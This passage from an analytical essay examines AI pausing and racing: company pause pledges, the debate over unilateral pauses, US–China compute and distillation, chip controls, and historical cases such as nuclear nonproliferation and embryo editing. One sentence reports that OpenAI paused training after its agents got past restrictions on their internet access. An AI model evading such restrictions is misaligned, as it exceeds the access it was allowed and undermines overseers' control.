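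One foreign competitor was careless. Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University claimed in 2004 and 2005 to have obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, but he had fabricated the results, and some of the eggs came from junior members of his laboratory. However, the South Korean government had its own reasons to support him, and he would probably have done the same work even if Bush had funded American scientists generously.

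### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

AI companies have more money at stake than the biologists of 1974. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to halt work that might be dangerous. It loosened that promise in February 2026, saying it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), the company explained that policymakers had come to put competitiveness and economic growth ahead of safety. Anthropic had hoped for rules that would also bind its rivals, but no such rules had been introduced.

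In June, Anthropic called for a system that would let governments and developers slow down together. It warned that a one-sided slowdown could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). In the same statement, Anthropic wrote that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead."

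If the main danger is that a careless rival gets ahead, the new condition makes sense. A company with a six-month lead can stop for up to six months without falling behind. But two companies that are level and both follow this condition will never pause, even if each would gladly stop alongside the other. The condition therefore rules out a pause when the race is close, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

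OpenAI has a similar escape clause. According to Rodriguez, it changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. One careless company entering the race can then lead others to lower standards they would otherwise have kept, even if no careful company leaves the field.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees at frontier AI companies signed a letter, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI development across the whole frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

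Under an earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop the related work, and the other developers would stop too once they were told. No company would then fall behind by pausing first, but companies that agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law.

### What rivals did when companies paused in 2026

OpenAI's pause over Astra was in August 2026, and on 31 August Anthropic announced that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after its agents got past restrictions on their internet access. Both companies were dealing with their own security problems, and neither asked its rivals to stop.

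OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, a few days before OpenAI's second pause became public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba all had new models by mid-November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capability and trailed it by three points on another, so OpenAI had paused twice without falling far behind its closest rival.

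This is weak evidence that companies lose little by pausing. Both companies paused, so comparing them hides part of the loss, and a delay of a few weeks is hard to detect when companies release models every few months. It is also weak evidence that rivals exploit a pause, because companies had probably done much of the work on their autumn models before it began. In Li Gan's model, rivals slow down somewhat when one of three companies almost stops, but pauses this short don't test that prediction.

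Rivals were more willing to copy audits than pauses. In September Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do so too. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that they will not get the access Altman promised. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

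Amodei describes how recruitment can lead to such copying. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, restraint can draw staff to a careful company as well as drive them away. But this is his own account of his own company, and recruits want to join Anthropic partly because it is near the front of the race. If a company stopped for years, its good reputation might no longer attract anyone.

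On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model gains its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company delayed because it had raised its safety standard for starting training and did not yet meet it, not because of an accident. It has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, monitoring and security, and is moving more than a hundred others. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei says they will make up for some of the delay.

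Anthropic chose to delay even though OpenAI's newest public model was about as good as its own, which went further than its February policy required. OpenAI responded within hours by proposing a limit on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence, but it did not announce a delay of its own. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November. Its investors knew that Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, but they did not know about the delay, which he announced eleven days later.

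### Should a careful company stop alone?

On 31 October, the blogger Scott Alexander started a dispute over this question among people who all fear superintelligence. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) attacks the view that careful companies and countries must stop at once whatever their rivals do, and that careful employees must quit. He calls this view SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness".

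Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a worldwide pause that lasts for decades. If that fails, his fallback is Plan C, in which the companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as they can, stop together just short of superintelligence, and use their lead for alignment research. They would then release a superintelligence just before their careless rivals could. He thinks the last few months before superintelligence are the most useful for research, because researchers could study and use very advanced AI. If the careful companies stop now, none of them will be in the lead during those months.

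The strength of this argument depends on how much safer the careful companies are and how likely stopping is to persuade others to stop. The numbers in this example and the table are invented. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a worldwide pause if the careful company keeps racing. The risk of catastrophe is 5 percent with a worldwide pause and 25 percent if the careful company wins the race. Continuing to race then carries a total risk of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 25 = 23 percent. The table shows how high stopping must raise the chance of a worldwide pause to carry less risk than racing.

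| The careful company | Risk if nobody follows | Chance of a worldwide pause needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for good, and the likely winner is twice as dangerous | 50% | 60% |
| Stops for good, and the likely winner is slightly more dangerous | 30% | 28% |
| Stops for some months, then resumes with a smaller lead | 27% | 18% |

Alexander has something like the top row in mind, where a company would have to be extremely persuasive to justify stopping. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends the bottom row. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he says that Alexander attacks the weakest form of a one-sided pause. In Irving's version, a company stops research on new capabilities, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes the research if others do not follow. If the pause fails, the company loses some months of lead but stays in the race.

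Irving argues that a company would find it hard to promise to stop once others do, even though it would seem to lose nothing by promising. It would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped, and companies do not usually act on such evidence. A company that stops by itself can define the pause to suit its own teams and needs no agreement on what counts. Under Irving's plan, though, the company must still decide at some point whether others have followed, so the plan mostly postpones the difficulty. Like Irving's plan, Anthropic's winter delay moves staff to safety work, but when it ends depends on Anthropic's own progress on safety rather than on what rivals do.

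Zvi accepts more of Alexander's argument than Irving does. He agrees that if every careful company and employee stopped, Plan C would be ruined, and he calls the case for preparing a fallback Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks a single resignation or a limited pause is different. An engineer who quits a large company barely changes its speed, and can tell the public why they left. Zvi expects reasonable steps like these to help Plan A and perhaps even Plan C. He also thinks it is wrong to build something that might kill everyone, even if someone else would build it otherwise.

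The same distinction applies to staff. A company that loses engineers who make its models more capable slows down a little, but one that loses the few people who test its models and argue for delay may carry on just as fast with less care. Someone who wants to weaken a race by quitting therefore does more good by leaving the engineering job than the testing job, but on the view that Alexander attacks, both should quit.

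Plan C also has to work. In an exchange that Zvi reproduces, Alexander put the overall risk of catastrophe from AI at 25 percent and gave a really good version of Plan C a more than 90 percent chance of working. He derived the second figure from the first, not from any research result. He reasoned that a good Plan C would be much better than what he actually expects, so its risk should be a little under half of 25 percent. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. If Habryka is right, the careful company's superintelligence might be almost as dangerous as a careless company's, and the careful company would lose little by stopping.

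A deeper objection is that everyone in a race tends to think they are the careful one. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) that Plan C is in practice the same as open jingoism, because in both cases the good side races to be first. He judges a strategy by what would happen if everyone adopted it. If American and Chinese companies all follow Plan C, each trying to widen its lead, the result is an ordinary race, and they lose the months they hoped to spend on safety.

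Alexander answered that war is evil, but nobody should ask Ukraine to surrender, and that nuclear weapons are terrible, but a country should not give up all of its own while its enemies keep theirs. Pace (2026) quotes these analogies in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and replies with a story about Mexico. Some drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens is arming to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterward. Pace asks whether the government, if it manages to stop the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

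These analogies differ in whom the second competitor threatens. Ukraine's army, in Alexander's analogy, mainly threatens the invading army, while the second militia in Pace's threatens the same people as the first, as a second wooden horse would in Katja Grace's image. Pace's analogy fits better if any company could lose control of its superintelligence. Alexander's fits better if a careless company will certainly build one unless a careful company does so first, and if the careful company can control its own. But Pace also assumes a government strong enough to stop both groups, and Alexander fears there won't be one.

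Few prominent campaigners ask for the unilateral pause that Alexander attacks. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, he quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes that the goal is not for one country to stop alone and fall behind, and David Krueger, who wants company leaders, and then the United States and China, to agree to a conditional pause. Zvi also denies that there is a consensus for pursuing only a stop. The dispute is therefore mostly about what a careful company should do while it waits for an agreement.

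### How much China depends on American models

In September Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). On this view, if the United States is seven months ahead, it can spend seven months on safety before China overtakes it.

An analysis published in December by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that the budget is larger than it looks, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American models, which is called distillation. They also copy methods that American companies have shown to work, and buy training data cheaply a few months after the Americans paid full price. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. On this argument,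 if American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have to slow down too or do more of the work themselves.

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to the research group Epoch. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used computing power to estimate how far they would trail without help. The top American companies have roughly 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, and going by past progress, that alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about half, or 6.5 months. ChinaTalk allows a little more for other kinds of drafting behind American companies and concludes that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind on its own.

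If American companies keep developing at full speed but hold each new model back for an extra six months of testing, the effect depends on how much the delay slows Chinese companies. The table shows this for a starting gap of seven months, with the simplifying assumption that American companies previously released models as soon as they had them.

| Chinese progress falls back by | Gap to the best released American model | Gap to the best unreleased American model |
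|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 1 month | 7 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 10 months |
| 6 months | 7 months | 13 months |

The longer wait never narrows the gap between what the two countries can build, and it widens the gap if China's progress depends at all on following American developers. American companies would lose some sales, but ChinaTalk doubts that all of those sales would go to Chinese competitors.

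A cut in computing power is riskier. If a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, gives American companies a 13-month lead without drafting, each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. Giving up half of their computing power would then reduce that lead to just under ten months, and giving up three quarters would reduce it to six and a half. After giving up three quarters, they would still be about three months ahead if drafting always removes half the lead, but they would have no lead left if it always removes 6.5 months. ChinaTalk judges that cuts of this kind would remove a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it, which seems right for moderate cuts.

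The conversion from computing power into months is also uncertain. Alexander's earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage is worth 14 to 29 months, and American companies could give up more of their lead. The essay concludes that safety rules would make too little difference to decide the race. The figure for distillation is based on little evidence, mainly experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

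Chinese companies may already be finding it harder to draft behind American ones. American companies now hide most of their models' reasoning, and ChinaTalk cites Anthropic's early estimate that this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If such defences hold, China will fall further behind whether or not the United States slows down. A slowdown would then set China back only a little more, because Chinese companies would already be learning less from American models, and supporters of pacing could not also credit the slowdown with the delay that the defences had caused. But the defences may not hold, because models that write software still show their code and the steps they take, and Chinese companies can learn from those. In one campaign that Anthropic uncovered, Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges, mostly to learn software engineering and long tasks.

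The estimate gives the least support to a complete halt. Chinese companies could keep learning from the American models already released and catch up in about seven months at the present pace, or perhaps 13 or 14 if they had to do everything themselves. After that they would be in the lead, with nobody to follow. They would probably still advance, though more slowly than the Americans do today, because they have a fraction of the computing power. A country that stopped alone for several years would need some other reason to expect China to stop.

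It is also doubtful that American leaders would use the lead to slow down if they had it. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Rodriguez reports in *China’s AI runs on American chips* that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, reasoned that "every month counts" because the United States is only six to nine months ahead. On that view, no lead would be long enough to justify slowing down. Abiri sees such a short lead as a reason to keep the safeguards.

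### Chip controls and China's own chips

The United States has tried to widen its lead by holding back China. Amodei considers this a condition for pacing, and Anthropic's essay on AI leadership in 2028 calls for tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that these measures would hurt.

Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips rented them in foreign data centres, especially in Southeast Asia. The newest restriction closes this gap in the controls. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to provide chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide a fifth of China's computing power for AI, and a third of what it can use to train its most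 advanced models.

The article puts this at six months of lead, the figure in its title. The rule of thumb behind the 13-month estimate gives a much smaller figure. If China lost a fifth of its computing power, the American advantage would grow from 16-fold to 20-fold, adding about one month to the lead. If it lost a third, the gain would be about two months. The six-month figure may be more accurate for companies that rent most of their chips, but anyone who plans to use the extra months for safety work should be wary of it.

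Chinese AI developers show signs of delay. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports from unnamed sources that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. Z.ai missed the planned November release of its next flagship model. That delay is weak evidence of the new rule's effect, because the rule had been in force for only a few days. One source blamed the delay partly on American defences against distillation, and said the rule could push the release into 2027. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president told analysts that training of the company's models would slow down.

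These are mostly forecasts, and the companies have reason to exaggerate if they want the rule relaxed. Older evidence is better. China has talented researchers and a large technology industry, yet its companies have a sixteenth of the computing power of American companies and rely on following their work to stay within seven months of them. American companies also spend far more, so the controls do not explain the whole difference, but Council on Foreign Relations speakers describe China as heavily reliant on American computing power.

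The controls have also moved work to Chinese chipmakers. Alibaba's chief executive says its models will increasingly train on chips from its own subsidiary. Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems that use Huawei's processors, as VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) notes that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to build a supply chain that needs no foreign technology. Even after the United States approved the sale of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, China in effect blocked it so that companies would buy Chinese chips.

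China had been subsidising its own chip industry for years before 2022. But its AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips as long as they could get them, so Chinese chipmakers lacked the demanding customers who help a manufacturer improve. US export controls gave them those customers and so probably sped up the industry's development, though nobody can say by how many years.

So far the Chinese chips have not filled the gap. The memory maker CXMT has begun to produce a type that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Stockpiled Nvidia chips will help the largest companies for a while, but smaller ones such as Moonshot have fewer. Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to VOA, says 2027 will be a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

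Whether the controls were worthwhile depends on when dangerous systems arrive. If they arrive within two or three years, the delay matters more than China's chip industry, which will still be catching up. Alexander thinks the Chinese expect to need ten years or more to match American chip production. If dangerous systems take that long, the controls may have deprived the United States of its best means of slowing China later. They would also have made a common rule harder to enforce, because inspectors could no longer trace most of the world's AI chips by starting with Nvidia and TSMC.

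## How a ban can lower the stakes

Chip controls are meant to slow a rival that still wants to win. A ban can also make winning less valuable, which gives even the developers it fails to stop less reason to hurry. When it does, the argument against bans has a false second premise, that a ban leaves the technology as valuable as before.

### Customers, investors and staff

A company that builds a forbidden product cannot advertise it, sign contracts with large customers or sue those who don't pay. Suppose that without a ban, winning the race would bring a company 80 from sales and 20 from private uses, such as trading on financial markets, while losing would cost it existing business worth 30. Its stakes, the difference between winning and losing, are 130. If a ban stops everyone from selling the new system, the winner gains only the 20 and the loser keeps its business, so the stakes fall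 to 20.

A ban lowers the value of superintelligence much less for anyone who expects to use it rather than sell it. A government that wants military superiority does not need customers, and a company might hope to get most of the value by running whole industries with its own system.

A ban may drive investors away even if the prize stays the same. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and has a one in four chance of returning $60 billion. The expected return is $15 billion, so the project is worth funding. If a ban adds a 40 percent chance that the police close the project before it pays anything, the expected return falls to $9 billion, and investors lose money on average. They also could not sell their shares openly. But a government could pay for such a project out of a secret budget.

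Skilled engineers have well-paid legal alternatives. Suppose an engineer who earns $1 million a year thinks each year of illegal work carries a 5 percent chance of a five-year prison sentence, or an average of three months in prison. If she would want $4 million to spend a year in prison, the illegal employer has to pay her twice her legal salary. It also cannot offer her a public reputation, which matters to many researchers. The people who accept anyway may be less cautious than those who refuse, so a shortage of staff can make a project more careless as well as slower. States can get around the shortage, as the Soviet Union did for its secret biological weapons programme.

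### Is AI an arms race?

Competitors also hurry because they are afraid of losing. A ban leaves them fewer rivals to fear, and if inspections show that nobody is building the technology, they have no reason to fear losing.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, doubts that AI developers are in an arms race. In her simple model of an arms race, two players each decide whether to build weapons. Building lowers a player's payoff by 1, but a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. Each player is therefore better off building, whatever the other does.

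She then supposes that building might destroy everything both players own, which is worth 10 to each. Let d be the chance of this if anybody builds. A player who builds alone can expect

10(1 − d) − 10d − 1 = 9 − 20d.

If neither player builds, both get zero, so building alone is worthwhile only if d is below 45 percent. If the other player is already building, a player gets −1 − 10d by joining in and −10 by refraining, so joining in is better until d reaches 90 percent. Grace gives the example of d at 50 percent, where each player does best by copying the other.

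By the same reasoning, a ban could make the technology more expensive to build or reduce what a lone developer can gain from it.

| | Both players can refrain if d is above | Building never pays if d is above |
|---|---|---|
| Grace's payoffs | 45% | 90% |
| Building costs 5 instead of 1 | 25% | 50% |
| A lone builder takes 4 instead of 10 | 21% | 75% |

None of these changes would restrain players who put the danger at 5 to 10 percent, which Grace gives as the median estimate among AI researchers. But her payoffs are made up, as she says, and in them extinction is no worse than being robbed by a rival. If each player loses 100 from extinction and the other payoffs stay the same, both can refrain once d is above about 8 percent. A player whose rival is already building would still join in until d reached 90 percent, because in this game a second builder adds no danger. The same is true in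 RAND's model.

A shared belief that the technology is dangerous makes winning the race less attractive. Grace points out that almost nobody eats sand, even without a treaty against it, because people know it would do them no good. If every leader thought of superintelligence that way, good information would achieve most of what a ban is meant to achieve. A ban might help spread this belief, since governments have to explain why they are forbidding something. But it might also convince a suspicious rival that the technology is worth having.

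Grace's friends object that if a rival is going to build superintelligence anyway and might use it badly, racing is worthwhile even at terrible odds. She replies with a model in which two players divide their effort between speed and safety. In one example, the rival puts everything into speed, and a player that puts everything into safety is certain to lose. The player should still put everything into safety if half of that work also makes the rival's system safer, because losing to a fairly safe rival is better than winning with an unsafe system. The result would change if the rival ignored the safety work. Grace calls her models flawed and claims only that it is far from obvious whether a competitor in this position should speed up.

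### Technologies that people left alone

Grace also argues that valuable technologies don't always get built. She lists several that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Development can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

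Grace presents the list as her guesses, and most of the technologies on it are delayed or rare rather than absent. About 30 countries have nuclear power stations, for example. Still, the question is whether bans make technology arrive sooner, and nothing on the list suggests that caution did. The list is not a fair test of this, because she was looking for examples of restraint, not for restrictions that backfired.

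Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, has compiled a longer list, which Grace drew on. It includes nuclear-powered aircraft, a 10-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller wanted to build, and radiological weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. By his count, states began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. He thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because unbuilt weapons leave few traces and historians tend to assume they would never have worked.

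The historians are sometimes right, since it is hard to imagine a target that would have needed Teller's bomb. A government that gives up a useless weapon may not give up a useful one. Maas accepts that motives are difficult to untangle and that cost or infighting often mattered more than caution. He also finds that several conditions that made restraint easier in the past are missing or weaker in AI. Earlier development was slow, a single institution often controlled the work, and the public disliked it. The work also offered no profitable products along the way, whereas AI companies sell each model while they build the next.

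### Nine nuclear states instead of 25

Nuclear weapons are the best-studied case of a valuable technology that most countries chose not to acquire. In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy said that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have it in the 1970s (Gard, 2012, *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). Nine countries have it today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five of them as nuclear states (Taipei Times, 2024). Israel, India and Pakistan refused to sign the treaty, and North Korea signed but later withdrew.

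Kennedy was describing a danger, not making a forecast. The secret study behind his warning was more cautious, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. It named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. China and Israel had them by then. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six warheads, which it dismantled in 1989. The study was therefore wrong about half its list, a smaller gap than the one between Kennedy's 25 countries and the actual nine. But theRemaining four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany, were rich, technically advanced countries that could probably have built a bomb and never did.

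Asterisk gives four reasons why so few countries went on to build nuclear weapons, and a ban could restrain AI developers in similar ways. The United States promised to protect allies that gave up their nuclear ambitions, so those allies had less to fear if an enemy got the bomb. After India's test, exporters restricted sales of the equipment needed to make bomb fuel. Sanctions and the threat of force gave governments more to lose by pursuing a programme. A norm against nuclear weapons also spread, and most governments came to see little military or political value in owning them. The Foreign Policy Association (2026) describes the whole arrangement as voluntary, and thinks countries keep to it because it makes them feel safer.

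Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions have worked, but that selection hides most of their success. If the threat of sanctions stops a government from starting a nuclear programme, nobody ever imposes them, so people remember the stubborn cases, such as North Korea.

Selection also makes it hard to tell what the treaty achieved. A country that never wanted nuclear weapons could sign without giving anything up. Suppose 80 such countries joined and 20 that wanted the bomb stayed out. Every member would comply even if the treaty had no effect.

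Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each country was to join the treaty in a given year, then comparing members with otherwise similar non-members. Members had a 1.14 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in any year, about one sixth of the 6.65 percent chance for non-members. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls this the most credible statistical answer so far. But governments that want a bomb hide their intentions, so members and non-members that look alike may differ in whether they want one. That difference would have to be quite large to reverse the result. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

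The commentary also describes how the treaty could restrain a country if a new leader wanted nuclear weapons after an earlier one had signed. To leave the treaty, the new leader would have to expel the inspectors, which would alert stronger countries to the plan while they could still stop it. A well-inspected ban on superintelligence could similarly restrain governments that later regretted signing it.

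There is little sign that the bomb became more attractive to the remaining countries as others renounced it, or that they hurried to build it. Both should have happened if the argument against bans applied to nuclear weapons. Pakistan wanted a bomb because of India, and other countries' decisions to do without one had little influence. Iraq, Libya and Syria had secret programmes but completed none of them. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* states that no country has produced nuclear weapons while it was subject to the treaty and its inspections.

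Like nuclear weapons, AI depends on a few conspicuous inputs. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which come from large special-purpose plants. Frontier AI needs chips from a few factories and data centres that use as much power as a town. But AI has mostly commercial uses, unlike bombs, which nobody sells to the public. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that it is also harder to exclude others from AI than from nuclear technology.

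The treaty also required less of the leading powers than a ban on superintelligence would. It let the five recognised nuclear states keep their weapons, and when the Cold War ended the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 warheads aimed at each other. The treaty restrained countries that were behind, whereas a ban would have to start by stopping the leading developers, who are American and Chinese. The world has so far survived having nine nuclear states but might not survive one uncontrolled superintelligence, so a ban would also have to be more complete.

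The other difference is time. According to Asterisk, governments needed three decades, and shocks such as India's test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, to make the nuclear rules strong, while AI companies replace their best models every few months. The nuclear rules are also now under strain. Belfer Center researchers note that Israel and the United States used force against Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026), a South Korean newspaper, reports that the treaty's latest review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document.

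### Edited babies

Most countries also refrain from heritable genome editing, which means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that the resulting child can pass on to its own children. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy this way until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad consensus in society. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence sets nearly the same two conditions. The summit had no power to enforce its position, but many countries already had laws against the practice. That same month, Congress barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for clinical trials of heritable editing. By 2020 more than 70 countries prohibited it, without any worldwide treaty.

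In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had worked in secret, and a Chinese court later found that he had forged the ethical approval. His own data showed that he had not reproduced the natural mutation that protects people against HIV. A third child was born in 2019. That December the court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000.

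This is close to what critics of bans predict, since careful scientists held back and a careless one went first. Their restraint may even have made the first birth more tempting, because nobody becomes world famous for something that other clinics already do. But it probably did not make the first birth come sooner, because without the laws and the statement, better-equipped laboratories could have tried in the three years before He Jiankui did.

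The aftermath fits the critics' argument less well. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. The Russian health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have started a pregnancy. China strengthened its criminal law in 2021. By the end of 2025, seven years after He's announcement, nobody else had publicly claimed the birth of a gene-edited baby.

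Investors largely stayed away until 2025, when several American companies announced plans to develop embryo editing. One of them, Preventive, raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI. Anthropic raised about 2,700 times as much when it sold shares to the public. Preventive says it will not start a pregnancy unless research shows the method is safe, and it has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates because of US restrictions. Also in 2025, three professional organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. The restraint kept most money out for a decade, but it seems to be weakening as the technique improves.

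Restraint lasted that long even though embryo editing needs only a fertility clinic and ordinary laboratory equipment, which are harder for inspectors to monitor than AI data centres. But doctors can lose their licences, scientists can lose their reputations, and parents are wary of an untested procedure on their child. Demand is also small because most couples who risk passing on a disease can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one, whereas AI companies have hundreds of millions of users. Progress is slow as well, since it takes years to learn whether an edited child is healthy, while an AI developer can test a new model within days. Nor did any government fear that another country would soon overpower it by editing embryos.

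### The physicists who stopped publishing

A rival also has less reason to race if it thinks the technology will not work. In early 1939, soon after German chemists split the uranium atom, the physicist Leo Szilárd asked colleagues in America, Britain and France to keep quiet about nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and in April it reported that each split atom releases several neutrons, which could split more atoms. That month German scientists wrote to their government about using uranium for power and explosives.

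Szilárd had more success in 1940. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson, at Columbia University, had found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good material for a reactor. Szilárd persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish. American journals soon began to hold back papers on fission. To protect their careers, some scientists submitted papers to establish that the discoveries were theirs but asked the journals to delay printing them, as Grace describes. Szilárd also suggested giving scientists funding to make up for the delay in credit.

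In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The German project relied on heavy water instead, which came from a single plant in Norway that the Allies later sabotaged and bombed. If Fermi had published, Bothe might have looked for his mistake. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, recognised the impurity problem, and some historians think the army decided that pure graphite would cost too much. Fermi's silence may therefore have made little difference in Germany.

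The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had helped to discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He inferred that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The Soviet government restarted its uranium research that September. Flyorov's letter was not the only cause, because Soviet spies had been reporting on British bomb research since the autumn of 1941.

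Szilárd needed the cooperation of only a few dozen physicists and journal editors, and heavy water had one important supplier. The supply of AI chips is nearly as concentrated, but thousands of engineers know the methods and move between companies, and rivals can learn from any model on sale. Fission also had no customers in 1940 who would have noticed a missing product. If American companies suddenly stopped releasing new models, Chinese officials could easily suspect a secret government project, as Flyorov did. A public ban would give them another explanation, and inspections would let them check it.
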